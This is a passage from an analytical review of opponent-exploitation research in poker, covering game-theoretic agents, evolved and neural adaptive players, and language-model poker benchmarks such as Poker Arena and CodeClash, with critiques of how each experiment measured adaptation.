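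Over all eight opponents, however, CFR5 did slightly better than the restricted Nash response. A counter-strategy for one opponent is useful only if the agent meets that opponent often enough or can recognize it. Because these strategies are static, the experiment measures how much an agent wins by exploiting a known fault and how much it loses when it is wrong about the fault. It doesn't measure how long an agent would take to find the fault during a match.

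### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm asked in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) whether an agent can exploit an opponent and still guarantee, on average over the whole match, at least the value of the game. A restricted Nash response does not guarantee this, because a hostile opponent can win up to the response's exploitability on every hand.

An agent can limit the risk of exploiting an opponent by risking only what it has gained from *gifts*, which are mistakes that lose money even against an equilibrium player. Suppose an opponent in Kuhn poker, the three-card game, has been making mistakes worth 0.05 chips a hand to an equilibrium player. After 20 hands, the agent has received one chip in gifts, so it can play a strategy with an exploitability of 0.25 chips a hand for up to four hands. If the opponent was only pretending to be weak, the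 agent can lose at most that one chip on average.

The agent has to count the expected value of the opponent's mistakes, not its own winnings. If it won a chip only through good cards, the opponent made no mistake, and risking that chip could leave the agent below the value of the game on average. Mistakes are hard to measure because an opponent's folded cards often remain hidden. To stay safe, the agent must then assume the opponent held whichever cards would make the play the smallest mistake.

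Every move in rock-paper-scissors earns the same against uniform random play, so the game has no gifts, meaning mistakes that lose even to an equilibrium strategy. Greenberg and Iocaine Powder therefore could not have won anything without taking a risk. Poker does have gifts, and once a safe agent has won enough from them, it can risk those winnings to exploit an opponent's frequency mistakes.

Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their methods in Kuhn poker. To mislead the agent, some opponents played a weak fixed strategy for the first 100 hands, then switched to the best response to the agent's strategy for the remaining 900. An agent that always played a best response to its model of the opponent did best against opponents that stayed weak, but fell below the value of the game against those that switched. The safe agents avoided this by giving up some profit against the weak opponents. Testing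 only against fixed strategies would have shown the safe agents' lower profit but not their advantage against opponents that switch.

### ASHE, an evolved adaptive player

Xun Li and Risto Miikkulainen built ASHE, the Adaptive System for Hold'Em, by evolving neural networks to model opponents instead of writing rules for it. They had many candidates play, kept the ones that won most, and made altered copies of them. *AlphaExploitem* classes ASHE among agents whose networks take summary statistics of the opponent's play as input instead of the full record of hands.

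The early version trained against four static players with extreme faults: one called almost everything, one bet and raised with any cards, one folded to nearly every bet, and one bet in proportion to the strength of its cards, revealing its hand. A single fixed strategy can't do well against all four, because bluffing wins money from the player who folds and loses it to the player who calls. Li and Miikkulainen then tested ASHE against these players, others with less extreme styles, and Slumbot. ASHE won much more from the weakest opponents than Slumbot did, and roughly tied with Slumbot head-to-head.

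The comparison with Slumbot can't show how much of this came from modelling opponents, since the two programs differ in almost every way. ASHE might simply have evolved a style that suits very weak opponents. A better control would be ASHE with its record of the opponent erased before every hand.

ASHE's results in the 2017 Annual Computer Poker Competition are consistent with those of the early tests. It exploited weak entrants well, winning far more from the field as a whole than Slumbot did, but it had little defence against strong ones and lost heavily to the agents placed above it in the instant runoff.

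### The same agent with its history hidden

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) tested its trained agent both with its earlier hands against the same opponent and with those hands blanked out, a control that the ASHE results lack. The agent plays Kuhn and Leduc poker using a neural network that processes the current hand and, in a separate part, every earlier hand against that opponent. It trained against strong past versions of itself, a wider selection of its older versions, and hand-written players with faults such as betting too much or too little.

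In Leduc poker, the agent won about one big blind per hand from the weak players when it had a history of earlier hands, roughly twice what it won without one. The cards, opponents and network were otherwise the same, so the difference must come from the history. In Kuhn poker, the agent with history won about 0.38 big blinds per hand, while an agent trained in the older way, only against strong versions of itself and without any history, won about 0.03.

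Hiding the history could exaggerate its value, because a network that has learned to rely on earlier hands may play badly without them. *AlphaExploitem* therefore also trained a network without any history against the same weak players. The full agent did better than this network, so its training opponents alone do not explain its advantage.

In Leduc poker, the advantage also held against weak players the agent had not met in training. In Kuhn poker, average profit in chips from unfamiliar players looked flat throughout training, but profit as a share of the maximum possible against each one kept rising. Averages in chips depend mainly on the most exploitable opponents, so they can hide progress against the rest.

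The results for *StratFormer* may have the same problem. Its agent played Leduc poker against six types of opponent, each at two strengths, and gained an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand over equilibrium play. The largest gain was 0.821. If the average weights all 12 opponents equally, that gain made up almost two thirds of the total, and the other 11 averaged only about 0.04. Comparing the agent with equilibrium play controls well for general skill, but an agent could average 0.106 by adapting a little to every opponent or by adapting very well to a single bad player.

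The weak players in both studies kept to one strategy, so neither result says much about what happens when an opponent changes.

#### How quickly the agent finds the fault

*Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) measures how quickly a learner discovers how to play against a fixed opponent. The learner starts by playing randomly and plays 4,680 hands of Leduc poker. After each hand, it updates its model of the opponent and computes a best response to that model for the next hand. The score is *regret*, the difference between what the learner's current strategy earns on average and what the best response to the actual opponent would earn, scaled so that results against different opponents can be compared. Because the score uses expected winnings, luck in the cards affects it only by changing what the learner observes.

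One method of adapting to an opponent starts from a library of known strategies. When the library could represent the opponent, regret fell below 0.01 within 110 hands. Against opponents outside the library, estimating the opponent's strategy directly from the hands worked better. Tests that use only opponents the agent's designer anticipated will therefore show the agent learning much faster than it would against other opponents.

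The same experiments tested a variant that, like BRPlayer, explored. At each decision, it had a 10% chance of playing at random. Against opponents outside the library, this almost tripled the average regret, from 0.49 to 1.4. The extra information did not make up for the losses from random play within 4,680 hands, though it might have in a longer match.

### What memory changed for language models

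A language model can adapt by reading earlier hands or its own notes. Vals AI lists adaptation across hands among the things its poker benchmark is meant to test, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues designed Game Arena's 100-hand blocks to measure it. But both publish one overall score per model, so a model that plays well from the first hand can rank first without adapting.

*Poker Arena*, listed in the programme of the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, varied the models' memory. Each model could keep up to 16,000 characters of notes on its opponents, who appeared under aliases such as "Player 4" so that the model could not rely on what it already knew about Grok or GPT. Over 50 sessions of 20 hands each, Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 and came first 14 times. Grok 4 was second of the seven models, with a gain of $3,705.

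For the memory test, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2 each played ten sessions of ten hands with notes from an earlier tournament, and ten more sessions with the same cards but no notes. The table shows the average result per session in chips, from a starting stack of 1,000.

| Model | Condition A | Condition B | Difference (A − B) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | −42.5 | 0.087 |
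| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 | +114.6 | 0.120 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 | −109.4 | 0.099 |

*Poker Arena* is inconsistent about which condition had the notes. In its main discussion, it is condition A, which would mean that memory helped GPT-5.4 and hurt the other two models. In the labels on its session results and chart, it is condition B, which would reverse all three conclusions. None of the differences is statistically significant. If the true effects are as large as the measured ones, detecting them reliably would take 20 to 30 pairs of sessions per model instead of ten.

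Claude's losses in condition A are also oddly uniform, at between 35 and 80 chips in every session. A player who folded nearly every hand would lose about that much in blinds, and a model that enters so few pots has little opportunity to use information about its opponents.

Even with the labeling problem resolved, the experiment would measure only the value of old notes. In every condition, the model's prompt included statistics on how often its opponents had entered pots and raised during the current session, so a model without notes could still adapt to them. To measure adaptation as a whole, a tester would have to hide the statistics as well as the notes.

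*Poker Arena* scores *opponent reading* separately. Half of this score measures how differently a model acts when different opponents are in the hand. The other half comes from a panel of language models that grade the model's written reasoning. They give full marks if it names an opponent, an observed habit and a matching change of plan. Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.46 out of 1. But a model can act differently because it held different cards, and it can describe an opponent's habits fluently without playing any better.

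One hand from the 38th session illustrates the difficulty. Claude held an ace and a queen of the same suit, and Grok had raised to $300. Claude re-raised to $700, explaining that Grok folded to such raises according to its notes. Grok folded, and Claude went on to win the pot from GPT-5.4. *Poker Arena* presents this as memory working as intended and says the notes had built up over earlier sessions, but it also describes every session as starting with empty notes. Claude also mentioned that Grok had been playing few hands that session, which Claude knew from the prompt. Its hand was also good enough that it might have re-raised anyway. Repeating this decision many times with the note deleted would show whether the note made a difference.

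### Programs that write poker programs

A language model can also adapt by writing a program and revising it between matches. The program makes every betting decision, so a match takes almost no compute and the tester can save each version.

Husky Hold'em Bench (2025) tests the first half of this process. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had leading language models write poker programs in Python and improve them over five rounds. The finished programs then played each other in a six-player round robin. According to the project's own description, *huskyholdem bench*, each game lasts 1,000 hands and net winnings determine the ranking.

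Claude 4 Sonnet came first. The best models' programs tended to have balanced or aggressive styles, while those from the lower-ranked models were more defensive. Because the models revise their programs before the tournament, a high place mostly reflects a good general design, or one that happens to suit the other programs. Testing whether the models can adapt to those particular opponents would require another round of revisions after the models had seen the tournament's results.

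*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) has models edit programs that compete in six games, including poker, which runs on the Husky engine. A tournament has 15 rounds. In each round, two models get up to 30 steps to edit their programs, which then play each other in 1,000 simulations. Both models receive the logs of these games before the next round. The models keep no memory between rounds except what they have written into their own files, and they can't see each other's code.

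Eight models each played ten poker tournaments against every other model, for a total of 4,200 rounds. The table shows their poker Elo ratings, based on which model won each tournament.

| Model | Poker rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1599 ± 64 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1429 ± 50 |
| o3 | 1277 ± 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1248 ± 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1233 ± 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 978 ± 48 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 945 ± 53 |
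| Grok Code Fast | 886 ± 54 |

GPT-5's rating implies that it would win about 73% of tournaments against GPT-5 mini and 88% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranked first across all six games. Some of its lead may not reflect poker skill, because a model also loses the round if its program fails to run and its opponent's works.

The ratings don't show whether GPT-5 adapted well or wrote a better program in the first round and kept its lead. Yang and colleagues offer more direct evidence, pooled from all six games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. For o3, the win rate was 65% overall and 26% after a loss. After five losses in a row, every model won the next round less than 15% of the time. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can't reconsider a failing strategy.

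That conclusion doesn't follow from these numbers alone. A model that never changed its program could beat seven opponents in every round and lose to three in every round. It would win 70% of its rounds but never win after a loss, because it would lose only to opponents that are better than it is. Winning almost a third of the time after a loss therefore suggests that something changed, although the opponent's program may have gotten worse. Replaying the next round with the losing program unedited would show how much the edits helped.

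The analysis of how the models worked is more convincing. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 review the models' actions, and checked its judgements against human ones on 100 examples. For every model except the two Claude Sonnets, more than 65% of rounds had edits with no basis in the logs or in any test the model had run. Many models only read the first lines of a log or calculated their latest win rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did so in about 20%. These figures cover all six games, so the rates in poker may differ.

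More information about an opponent did not necessarily help. In a version of one of the other games, three models could read the opponent's code from the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5's win rate fell by 1.8 percentage points even though it looked at the code in 99% of rounds, while GPT-5's rose by 7.8 points though it looked in 13%. GPT-5's results seem more likely to come from better general programming than from close study of its opponents.

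A tester could check this for poker by saving the programs and running them against new opponents. If GPT-5's last program beats the opponent's last program but does no better than GPT-5's first program against the new opponents, the revisions were specific to that opponent. If it does better against all of them, GPT-5 has learned to write a better poker program. Yang and colleagues used fixed opponents written by people in two of their other games, which at least ensures that any change in the results comes from the model's own edits.

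Sreedhar reports that at No Limit, a student contest in November 2026, teams had 60 minutes to build a program for a version of poker that none of them had seen before. The programs then played 10,000 simulated games against each other. OpenAI, the venture capital firm Sequoia and the trading firm Citadel Securities hosted the event. More than 10,000 people applied and over 330 attended.

Teams could use AI tools to write their code. Juliana Li, a Harvard student who competed, had AI agents research poker programs beforehand, and said that the top teams she spoke to had studied why their programs lost. She also said that a team could do quite well without understanding the variant or even knowing how to play poker. A good result in this contest therefore reflects preparation, the AI tools and fast work on new rules. To find out which teams could adapt to their opponents, the contest would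 need a second hour of editing against the same opponents.
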